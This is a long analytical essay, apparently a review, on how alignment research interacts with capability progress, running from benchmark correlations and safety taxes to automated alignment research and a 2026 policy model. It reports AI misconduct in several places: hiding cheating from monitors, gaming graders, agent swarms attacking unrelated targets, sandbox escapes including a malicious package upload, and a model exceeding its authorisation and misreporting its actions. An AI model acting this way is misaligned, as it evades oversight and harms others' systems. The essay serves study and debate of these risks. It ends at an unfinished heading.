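The post argued that small early gains can compound into large ones. Commenters replied that under steady exponential growth, the time saved stays the same. If capability doubles every year and a project raises it by 7% today, every later level arrives about five weeks sooner, because log₂ 1.07 is about 0.1 years. The time saved would grow only if the gain had some further effect, such as attracting new investors, which Habryka thought ChatGPT had done.

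The estimates of A and B are averages, and the history of RLHF suggests that a few projects matter much more than the rest. Another participant in Christiano's thread made this point, citing RLHF and the H3 architecture as signs that safety researchers have unusually valuable ideas. Christiano replied that clever ideas matter less than spending money on scale, as safety-minded people had done on purpose with GPT-3. His "less than 1%" therefore covers only accidental side effects, not the effects of safety-minded people scaling up models or founding AI companies.

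### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' results.

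For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking by safety with their ranking by capability, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Here is the calculation for four invented models and two capability benchmarks:

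| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Not flattering the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.71 | 35 | 50 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.32 | 45 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.06 | 42 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 2.08 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

With only two benchmarks that rise together, the method weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Ranking the models by truthfulness gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that B and C are swapped. Each of those two differs by one rank, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A developer could expect a higher truthfulness score just from training a more capable model, but should also expect the model to flatter more and to be no better at resisting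 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The real results varied widely:

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
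| Answers graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 78% |
| Shows less social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Is as accurate as it is confident | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20% |
| Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28% |
| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

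For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The five safety benchmarks at the top of the table were therefore no more distinct from capability than the capability benchmarks were from each other. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for about half of the safety benchmarks they tried. The weapons knowledge benchmark consists of factual questions, and models score lower for answering them correctly, so its strong negative correlation is less surprising.

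Small differences in how a benchmark measures something can matter a lot. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, correlated with accuracy at 96%. It is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09 because it is more accurate.

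One reader objected that newer models tend to have had more capability training and more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without either causing the other. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing models with particular safety training. The team agreed that the correlations depend on the models chosen and do not show causation. They offered the correlations as a first guess at which safety problems will remain as models grow.

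Their results for base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training, partly answer the objection. TruthfulQA scores still had a 70% correlation with capability, and MT-Bench scores 64%, so later safety training cannot explain most of the connection. But they tested only open models from 2024 or earlier, and correlations can change. TruthfulQA scores, for example, had seemed less tied to scale among weaker models.

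Ren and colleagues went further than their data when they described much of scalable oversight as repackaged capability research. Their evidence was that models' own scores on QuALITY and GPQA rise with capability. But researchers studying debate used the QuALITY stories to test whether debates make a judge more accurate, and a model's own reading score doesn't measure that. Ren and colleagues anticipated this kind of argument, saying that rules about how to use a benchmark tend to erode. They gave the example of Google DeepMind reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison. This is a good reason to distrust safety claims in advertising, but it isn't evidence against the debate experiments.

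A high correlation is also better evidence about *a*, the time safety gains from a project, than about *b*, the time by which the project brings capabilities forward. It suggests that ordinary progress would have raised the safety score anyway, which makes *a* small, but it does not show that trying to raise the score will make models more capable. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve, such as jailbreaks and flattery.

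### What safety training costs a reasoning model

The alignment tax compares one model before and after safety training, which avoids the problem of comparing models with different histories. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change for reasoning models as

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

where J is performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before safety training and θ for its parameters afterwards. If Δ is negative, the model has paid a "safety tax".

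Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this on open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version the model refused after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. In the other, called SafeChain, it reasoned at length first. These are the results for a model called s1.1:

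| Stage | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

For short refusals, Δ is 32.5 − 63.4, or about −31 points, so the model does worse on these tests than it did before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points but stopped far fewer harmful answers. The table also shows that reasoning training reduced safety, more than tripling the rate of harmful answers.

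The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this. The result seems to depend on the model. On GPQA, a DeepSeek model lost only 1 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggested that the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, which therefore resembled what the smaller model would have written. Bai and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for the losses of Anthropic's small chat models in 2022. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

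These numbers probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. Huang and colleagues did not mix reasoning problems into the safety training, and mixing in ordinary text had repaired much of the damage to InstructGPT. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss on it amounts to three problems. Some of the "harmful" questions are also mild. One asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and it is debatable whether refusing to answer makes a model better aligned.

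Other researchers have tried to lower the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the best remedy was model merging, which combines the parameters of several models. The survey concludes that existing remedies help but leave a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more recent attempts, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning and using shorter reasoning in the safety examples. The method in *SAVeR²* selects training questions of moderate difficulty and uses verifiable rewards, a technique borrowed from capability research, where it is used to train reasoning models.

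A positive tax is mildly reassuring about side effects, since training that makes a model reason worse is unlikely to speed up the development of models that reason better. But it also discourages adoption, as with InstructGPT.

### Ngo, Critch and judging risk by risk

Everything above assumes that dividing research into safety and capability is useful. By 2024 Ngo had come to think that the division was confused, because "alignment" and "capabilities" are good terms for describing AI systems but not for classifying research. He argued that a discovery's effects are hard to predict. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches, for example, led to principles that cover all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they expect different dangers. And most machine learning research improves performance on narrow tasks, so Ngo would not count it as either kind.

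Ngo proposed sorting research by whether it deals with a model's worst behaviour or its average performance, and by whether it aims to understand the model's internal reasoning or only to get good results. He would reserve the term "alignment research" for work on worst-case behaviour that is aimed at understanding the model, and "capability research" for engineering that raises average performance.

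CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for finding bugs in code, is close to the capability end by Ngo's standard, because it mostly catches ordinary bugs and people learn little from it about how models think. Its developers could move the project towards alignment by having it look for flaws that a model hid on purpose, and by studying how that model represents those flaws internally.

Ngo's properties are better for identifying research that helps with alignment than for predicting its side effects on capabilities. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads to understand how models work, but their findings also helped others design H3. Work called alignment research also often lacks Ngo's properties. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) also separates worst-case from average-case research. In its pilot check of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial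 results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded all ten papers, and the sample is so small that the true share reporting worst-case or adversarial results could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

A commenter preferred to define alignment research as research whose goal is to make AI aligned. Ngo replied that this would include people who train a leading model to study its safety, and he thought some of Anthropic's scaling team saw their work that way. He also worried that funders would start rewarding people for professing the right beliefs. The commenter answered that funders should judge whether a proposal is useful, and that the definition was meant to advise researchers on what to aim for.

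Andrew Critch, an AI researcher concerned with existential risk, rejected the division more firmly in 2024. He argued that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning that they bring advanced AI sooner. This is because companies can immediately use, in their products and their own programming tools, better ways of making AI do what people want. Critch did not think this was always bad. If computing power builds up before anyone knows how to use it, AI might later advance more abruptly. He was also glad that the public got to see GPT-4 early.

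Critch's claim is compatible with Christiano's estimate, because methods can almost always speed up AI development but do so only slightly. They differ more in their advice. Critch wanted researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. For example, a company could use a bug-finding critic only to check training data, give it to the programmers building its next model, or sell it to everyone. The same research could mostly improve safety in the first case and mostly speed up AI development in the second.

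Another proposal, from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is to drop the labels "alignment" and "capabilities" and judge each project by its effect on each risk. The contributor's example was scalable oversight, which gives AI systems more accurate feedback and so makes them less likely to learn the wrong goals. It also makes them more commercially attractive, which may hasten misuse and arms races.

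Under this method, fewer hidden flaws in training data would count as a benefit of the critic, and faster AI development as a drawback. Help with computer security could count as either, since defenders and attackers both want to find bugs. This gives a fuller picture than a single ratio of safety to capability, but it needs an estimate for each risk, and those estimates go out of date. McAleese and colleagues thought CriticGPT was too weak to matter to attackers, but the developers of a stronger critic would have to reassess that risk.

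## Whether alignment research must wait for capable models, 2022–2026

Researchers who worry about speeding up AI can avoid much of the risk by working only with small or old models. From 2022, several people argued that this caution gives up too much, because the best alignment research needs the strongest available models. If they are right, alignment research depends on capability research to produce those models, even when the two share no methods.

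### The case for strong models

Kaj Sotala (2022), in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, took the argument furthest. Sotala had given up studying AI strategy, including how quickly an AI might become superintelligent, because too much depended on how people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. One wrong assumption could make a whole paper worthless.

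Language models had given alignment researchers more to study. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, was running experiments on them that would have been impossible before the deep learning boom, and it hoped the results would carry over to later systems. When InstructGPT lacked an answer, it made up a confident one. This gave alignment researchers an early example of something like deception, and it gave product developers a reason to work on the same problem. Sotala concluded that people should do capability research while limited computing power kept it fairly slow, because delay might lead to a later rush of progress that left little time to study the systems that matter.

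A commenter framed this as a choice between ten years until AGI, in which researchers see the kind of system that leads to it only in the last two, and six years in which they see it throughout. Suppose a year of alignment research without such a system is worth a fraction *f* of a year with one. The first option is then worth 2 + 8*f* and the second 6, so the shorter schedule is better whenever *f* is less than a half. Much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about *f*, and about whether faster capability research gives researchers more years with the relevant system.

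In early 2023, two AI companies made milder versions of the argument. Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needed to rise.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons for doing safety research on leading models. The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level. Methods such as Constitutional AI and debate work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can produce convincing evidence of the danger.

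Anthropic admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the development of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful groups studying outdated systems. To limit the harm, it generally did not publish its capability research. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after other companies' public models had come closer to matching its capabilities.

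The history of these methods supports the second reason only in part. Constitutional AI needed a model that could recognize harm and rewrite an answer, but researchers tested debate on pictures of digits in 2018 and with human debaters in 2020, and learned something both times. The third reason is weak in a different way, because it applies to every generation of models. However strong today's best model is, the next one might behave differently, so a company can never use this argument to decide when to stop building.

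Scott Alexander made a similar complaint about OpenAI in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined an oil company that does not regret its past drilling, does not plan to stop, and promises to do a superb job on climate change later. Even if its managers were honest, he thought, their profits might bias them towards waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes.

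In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), an AI company leader, called for slower progress but defended not having slowed down in 2023. He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considered current models an almost endless source of insight, so he thought an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

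The comparison with bacteria is too strong. Constitutional AI, the study of over-optimized reward models and OpenAI's work on process supervision date from 2022 and 2023 and remained relevant to much stronger systems. People could also have used extra time for theory or legislation, which need no model. Amodei's argument is stronger for agents. Nobody in 2023 could have studied how a swarm of AI agents breaks into other companies' computers, because no model could do it.

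### Thinking that takes years

Soares had already argued against the idea that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he asked readers to suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can split up 900 of them, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of thought that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

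If AGI is 26 years away, there is a year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves 24, which is too few to finish the four long lines of thought, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the other work. In the terms used earlier, a project that speeds up only the divisible work has an *a* of zero, because the safety work still can't finish before its slowest part does. Its *b*, the time by which it brings capabilities forward, then uses up the spare year.

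Soares considered observing how existing models behave to be divisible work, because many researchers can do it at once. His main example of slow work was finding the right concepts. He thought mathematics and physics often advance when one generation builds up a subject around subtly wrong ideas and the next is young enough to replace them. But the 25 years are only illustrative, and nobody knows whether any line of thought in alignment takes that long. The argument also favours the theoretical research that Soares's own institute did. He was more willing to accept side effects from such theory than from work on language models.

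Six months later, Steven Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, used the term in his title for work that people can do only just before someone runs a dangerous AGI, or even afterwards. Some of this work is unavoidable. For example, nobody can check what a bug in a line of AGI source code would do until the code exists. But Byrnes thought it a mistake to hurry towards that stage to start the work sooner. Bringing that stage forward by some number of years is like having every alignment researcher hibernate for that long, when they could work during those years and still do the endgame work later.

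Byrnes also expected the last stage to be a bad time to do research. Developers would be rushing because someone less careful might deploy first. They could not train many new specialists in a few months, and persuading sceptics or building complicated tools takes years. He warned that researchers might see a failure without knowing how to fix it. A team trying to correct a deceptive system might only teach it to avoid getting caught. OpenAI later saw a small version of this when it penalized a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, and the model kept cheating without mentioning it. Byrnes also warned that the right fix might be to discard the whole design, when there was no time left to start again.

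The same objection appeared in the comments on Sotala's post, but it allowed that more capability research now might help if it made AGI arrive more gradually. For that to happen, something else, such as a shortage of computing power, would have to hold AGI back. Byrnes doubted that computing power would be the limit, because he believed existing chips would be enough once someone found the right algorithms. Language models have since improved largely through enormous spending on chips, which supports Sotala's view, at least for language models.

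Strong models can help alignment research even if building stronger ones would not. One reader of Byrnes's post thought that alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to do if capabilities had stayed at their 2007 level for 50 years, but that they were very far from that point in 2023. The history of interpretability supports this view. GPT-3 was nearly two years old when Anthropic published its explanation of induction heads, and researchers were still testing that explanation on larger models in 2025. A commenter on Sotala's post compared most AI experiments to running an engine and noting whether it does better than expected, when engineers need thermometers and pressure gauges inside it. Sotala answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet. That was a good defence of having built GPT-3, but it is a weaker reason to build a larger model before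 anyone has found ways to measure what happens inside the last one.

Anthropic's argument is strongest on access to models. Companies rarely let outsiders examine the internals of their best models, so a safety group that doesn't build its own may have to study weaker ones. Building a leading model solves this problem for one group, but other companies could solve it for many groups by giving safety researchers access to their models.

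### AI as the alignment researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan that required alignment research to wait for capable models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), people would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so methods such as RLHF would stop working. The company therefore wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast computing power, and have it work out how to align superintelligence. It set a four-year deadline and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

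The first automated researcher would itself have to be aligned. OpenAI planned to train it with AI systems that help people judge difficult work, and to study how it behaves on tasks nobody can supervise. OpenAI also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

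The plan was also to bring in people from capability research. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said he particularly wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had done little alignment work. The idea persisted after OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, when both leaders left.

Automation changes the argument about time in two ways. The first concerns who has the best models when AI begins to do research. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that three companies had them in early 2023 and that one of them, Anthropic, focused on safety, so about a third of automated research might go to alignment. Two years later there might be eight such companies, and the share might fall to an eighth. Starting automated research early could then be better for safety. The commenter listed several conditions, including that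 these AIs can do useful alignment research and either aren't trying to overthrow humanity or are unable to. The estimate also depends on each company doing the same amount of research and on all of Anthropic's work being safety work.

The second concerns Soares's long lines of thought. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), imagine up to hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI, each working perhaps 50 times as fast as a person. At that speed, 25 years of thinking take six months. If conceptual work is slow only because people think slowly, this would greatly weaken Soares's argument. It would help less if the work needs long experiments, or a new generation that sees the problem differently. Copies of one model may all start from the same wrong idea, and Greenblatt and Stastny worry that AIs could form echo chambers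 that stop them from changing their minds.

People also have to decide whether to trust the AIs that do this research. One suggestion in the discussion of Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) was to have a varied group of AIs imitate a known safety researcher. Each imitation would go wrong in a slightly different way, so the others could notice and correct its errors. An AI might still do six-month tasks honestly while planning to defect once it was put in charge of building its successor. The hope was that people could detect such a thought.

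### Training the skills that safety work needs

Greenblatt and Stastny think competition may leave developers little choice but to let AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and deciding on strategy. They would rather have more time for safety work, and they describe a rushed handover as hugely risky. If a handover has to happen, they want the AI to be only slightly more capable than the job requires, at about the level of top human experts, because such an AI is easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming against people. They guess that, given a good start, it would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over rivals.

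AIs may become dangerous before they become good at safety work. Companies train models heavily on programming, where they can quickly test whether the work is right. An AI in charge of safety also needs to do confusing conceptual research, foresee problems and make strategic decisions that nobody can check for years. Greenblatt and Stastny propose deliberately training models in these skills.

Suppose AIs would by default be able to take over safety research in 2031, but would become very dangerous in 2030. Training that brings the first date forward two years, to 2029, without changing the second would give the AIs a year to do safety research before they become very dangerous. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration of AI progress may be unavoidable, but they advise against simply making AI more useful in most circumstances, because that would clearly speed up progress.

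Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, had hoped to make AIs better at philosophy so that aligned ones could help align the next generation. He came to think this might be too hard, and in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) he proposed training strategic competence instead. An AI with good strategic judgment might realize that it wasn't ready to build a stronger successor safely, and help people arrange a pause.

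Strategy and philosophy both offer little feedback, but Wei Dai thought strategy might be easier to train because people better understand what success means in it and models already learn simpler kinds of strategy. He warned that a misaligned AI could use the same skill to take power. One commenter pointed out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate the world. Better advice from an AI would not give them that ability unless the AI also had considerable influence.

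### Do the two kinds of research share bottlenecks?

Later in 2026 a critic on LessWrong argued against this family of proposals. The critic wrote that AIs are bad at alignment research because they reason poorly about messy questions, judge evidence badly and become unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. The same weaknesses hold back AI research in general, the critic argued, so fixing them for alignment will probably speed up capabilities too and leave less time for slow projects such as building support for a pause.

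The critic's main example was the prompt "let's think step by step", which had looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers. It worked on all kinds of problems and helped inspire reasoning models. A method that improves only philosophy today might similarly show other developers how to improve something else. The critic also thought trust was a bigger obstacle than skill. Since models still flatter users and depart from their developers' rules, people couldn't safely rely on even a brilliant AI alignment researcher, so working on alignment directly would be better.

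In a reply, a commenter who had helped build a dataset for teaching models decision theory distinguished training methods from data. The commenter said that new methods tend to spread, but that people can improve a model's philosophy without inventing one, by recording philosophers' discussions, writing test questions, or doing the tedious work of adapting an existing method to the subject. By analogy, the commenter said, one of the very few living speakers of Ainu could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them any better at debating ethics in English.

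The commenter gave informal evidence. Capability researchers often said that a proposed philosophy dataset was too far from what customers do with models to help much. While working on the decision theory dataset, the commenter had also seen Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 reason that one action was better than another "because 0>1", but did not remember those models making such mistakes when they did mathematics elsewhere. Their mathematical skill had apparently not carried over to decision theory.

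The critic also feared that training in open-ended thought would make models better at inventing new architectures. The commenter thought verifiable rewards were a much better way to do that. If a model makes a billion attempts at a mathematics problem, an automatic check can reward the one that uses a clever new idea. But nobody can pick out the one good philosophical argument in a billion, and a learned grader would probably reward nonsense. Anyone who wanted more inventive capability research would therefore train on mathematics or programming first, as companies already do.

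This reply works best for questions such as what a person ought to value, where there may be no facts about the world to predict. It works less well for the full range of skills Greenblatt and Stastny want to train. Choosing promising experiments is valuable in any AI laboratory, whether the experiments concern deception or a faster architecture. For the same reason, the critic granted that philosophy, narrowly defined, was unlikely to help much with automating AI development.

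The commenter was more worried about a different side effect, that safety research could make models better at finding holes in the systems that keep AIs under control. Few companies train models to do this, so a small safety group that did could greatly improve a dangerous skill. The same group could hardly add to models' skill at AI research, because companies already spend so much on training for it.

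### How well models do each kind of research

By September 2026 AI was doing a good deal of capability research. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered the new GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

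Poor judgment may hold back alignment research more than capability research, even if the critic is right that it holds back both. A benchmark soon exposes a bad idea for making models stronger, while a bad idea about what an AI ought to value can persist for years. Better judgment would then help both fields but help alignment more, which is roughly what Greenblatt and Stastny are counting on.

AI can already do alignment research well when the results have a clear score. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct labels. After five more days and about $18,000, the copies of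 Claude had closed 97% of it.

The best method also worked on new mathematics problems but less well on programming, and a first trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement. Some of the copies tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it instructed the strong model to ignore its supervisor. Anthropic had picked a problem where the goal was to raise a single number, and capability researchers also routinely run many training experiments to do that. The result is good evidence that AI can speed up this part of alignment research, but little evidence about the part that Greenblatt and Stastny worry about.

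*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argued that AI was quickly taking over the technical work, leaving people with the harder work of turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions matter. AI could suggest precise versions of a problem, but people still had to judge whether a version captured the original worry. Africa did not expect this to change within 18 months. By this account, experienced researchers with good judgment become more valuable as experiments become easier to run.

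Some alignment research may be easier to automate than capability research because its tasks are shorter. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI takeoff?* expected future AIs to do very well on tasks that take hours but fail at those that take months. Capability research would then be hard to automate because so much of it would consist of long tasks, while many alignment projects could still consist of short ones. Task length would instead be a disadvantage for the theoretical work that Soares has in mind, where a single line of thought may take longer than any other task.

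Strong models have also arrived in theoretical research before anyone was ready to use them for safety. In May 2026, Yudhister Kumar predicted near-superhuman AI mathematicians by early 2027 and argued in *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* (2026) that they would help safety more than capabilities. As far as he knew, almost nobody was then building the tools to turn $100 million worth of computing power into mathematics that would make AI safer. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Latent Space.

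## Slowing capabilities so that safety can catch up, 2025–2026

Bostrom's idea of differential progress included slowing dangerous work, but alignment researchers have mostly tried to speed up protective work. In 2026, some AI companies began to slow their own capability work after their models broke into other organizations' computers.

### Why a longer stay at each level helps

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that racing would make AI less safe even if alignment research needs strong models and slowing capability research might therefore slow it just as much. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. They therefore get less done before AI reaches any given level of capability.

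People disagree about whether slowing capabilities would help safety catch up, and an example shows why. Suppose stronger models make safety research more productive, so that researchers make 1 unit of progress a month with the first generation of models, 2 with the second and 4 with the third.

| Schedule | First generation | Second | Third | Total before the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months each | 6 | 12 | 24 | 42 |
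| Three months each | 3 | 6 | 12 | 21 |

After nine months, the faster schedule has produced 21 units of safety progress and the slower one 12, because researchers on the faster schedule have already worked with the third generation. But they now face the fourth generation with those 21 units, while researchers on the slower schedule will have 42 when they reach it. Progress per generation matters more if danger comes from capability, but progress per month matters more for a danger that arrives on a fixed date whatever the developer does, such as a rival's model.

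Six extra months add 6 units with the first generation of models and 24 with the third. So the belief that safety research needs strong models, which some people used to argue for building them sooner, also supports keeping each one longer before building the next. This assumes that researchers keep learning from a model long after its release, as the history of induction heads suggests they do.

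Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added that many safety methods help only a developer who is able to stop. They borrowed a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and capability research raises the level the developer has reached. The developer can use audits and tests for dangerous abilities to find out when its capabilities are about to pass the safe level, but in a race it may carry on anyway.

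### A model of pace and risk

An economist, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put similar ideas into equations. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period,

pace of capability = φ × √(xK),

where *K* is a company's total computing power, *x* is the share it spends on capability research, and φ is the productivity of that research, which rises as AI gets better at helping.

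If a company halves its research computing, *x*, its pace is multiplied by √0.5, a drop of about 29%. That alone would stretch a period of 18 months to about 25. Gan calculates 22.1 months, because computing power in the model doubles every six months, so a slower company has more of it when it reaches each later level. Halving research computing therefore gains about four months. The square root is an assumption, and a different exponent would change the result.

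The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

risk = (danger of having the current AI + danger of each advance × pace) × exp(−S),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the risk at every later level by exp(−1.03), or 0.36. Slowing down gives *S* more time to grow but also means more months of living with each dangerous system. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only add exposure, and no company in the model would want it. The baseline also has safety knowledge growing at the same rate however capable AI is, so it leaves out the benefit of working with stronger models.

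Gan then compared companies that compete with companies under a common rule:

| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The table's first row is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the table illustrates what competition can do and is not a forecast. In the model, companies race because each keeps the whole commercial benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds.

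When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 63% if companies kept their old speed. But because speed was now less dangerous, the companies raised their research share to 61%, and the chance fell only to 66%, losing about a quarter of the safety gain. Safety research can therefore bring capabilities forward even if it shares no methods, people or inputs with capability research.

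### Agents that got out

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI was speeding up progress by helping to build its successors. The other was a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of their members for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

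He did not regard this as one company's failure. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which Claude models escaped, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). An outside partner had misconfigured the network isolation, and one of the models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was training to look up information got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was the company's second pause in three months. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a human reviewer got the alert three minutes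 later. The training already penalized such escapes. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one with more alignment work. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the company's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, above all in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But in tests the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what a user had authorized and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), and both are serious faults in an agent that works unsupervised.

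The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is unusually clear evidence that poor alignment can hold back a more capable model. It also shows the commercial value of alignment research, since OpenAI had already paid to train the model and better alignment would have let the company sell it. The more often alignment limits releases, the more alignment research will speed them up, as Habryka said RLHF had done for chatbots. In this case the limit did not last long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research.

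Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected that a private company should not be making it. A company under more pressure might have interpreted the same test results differently.

### Anthropic's delay

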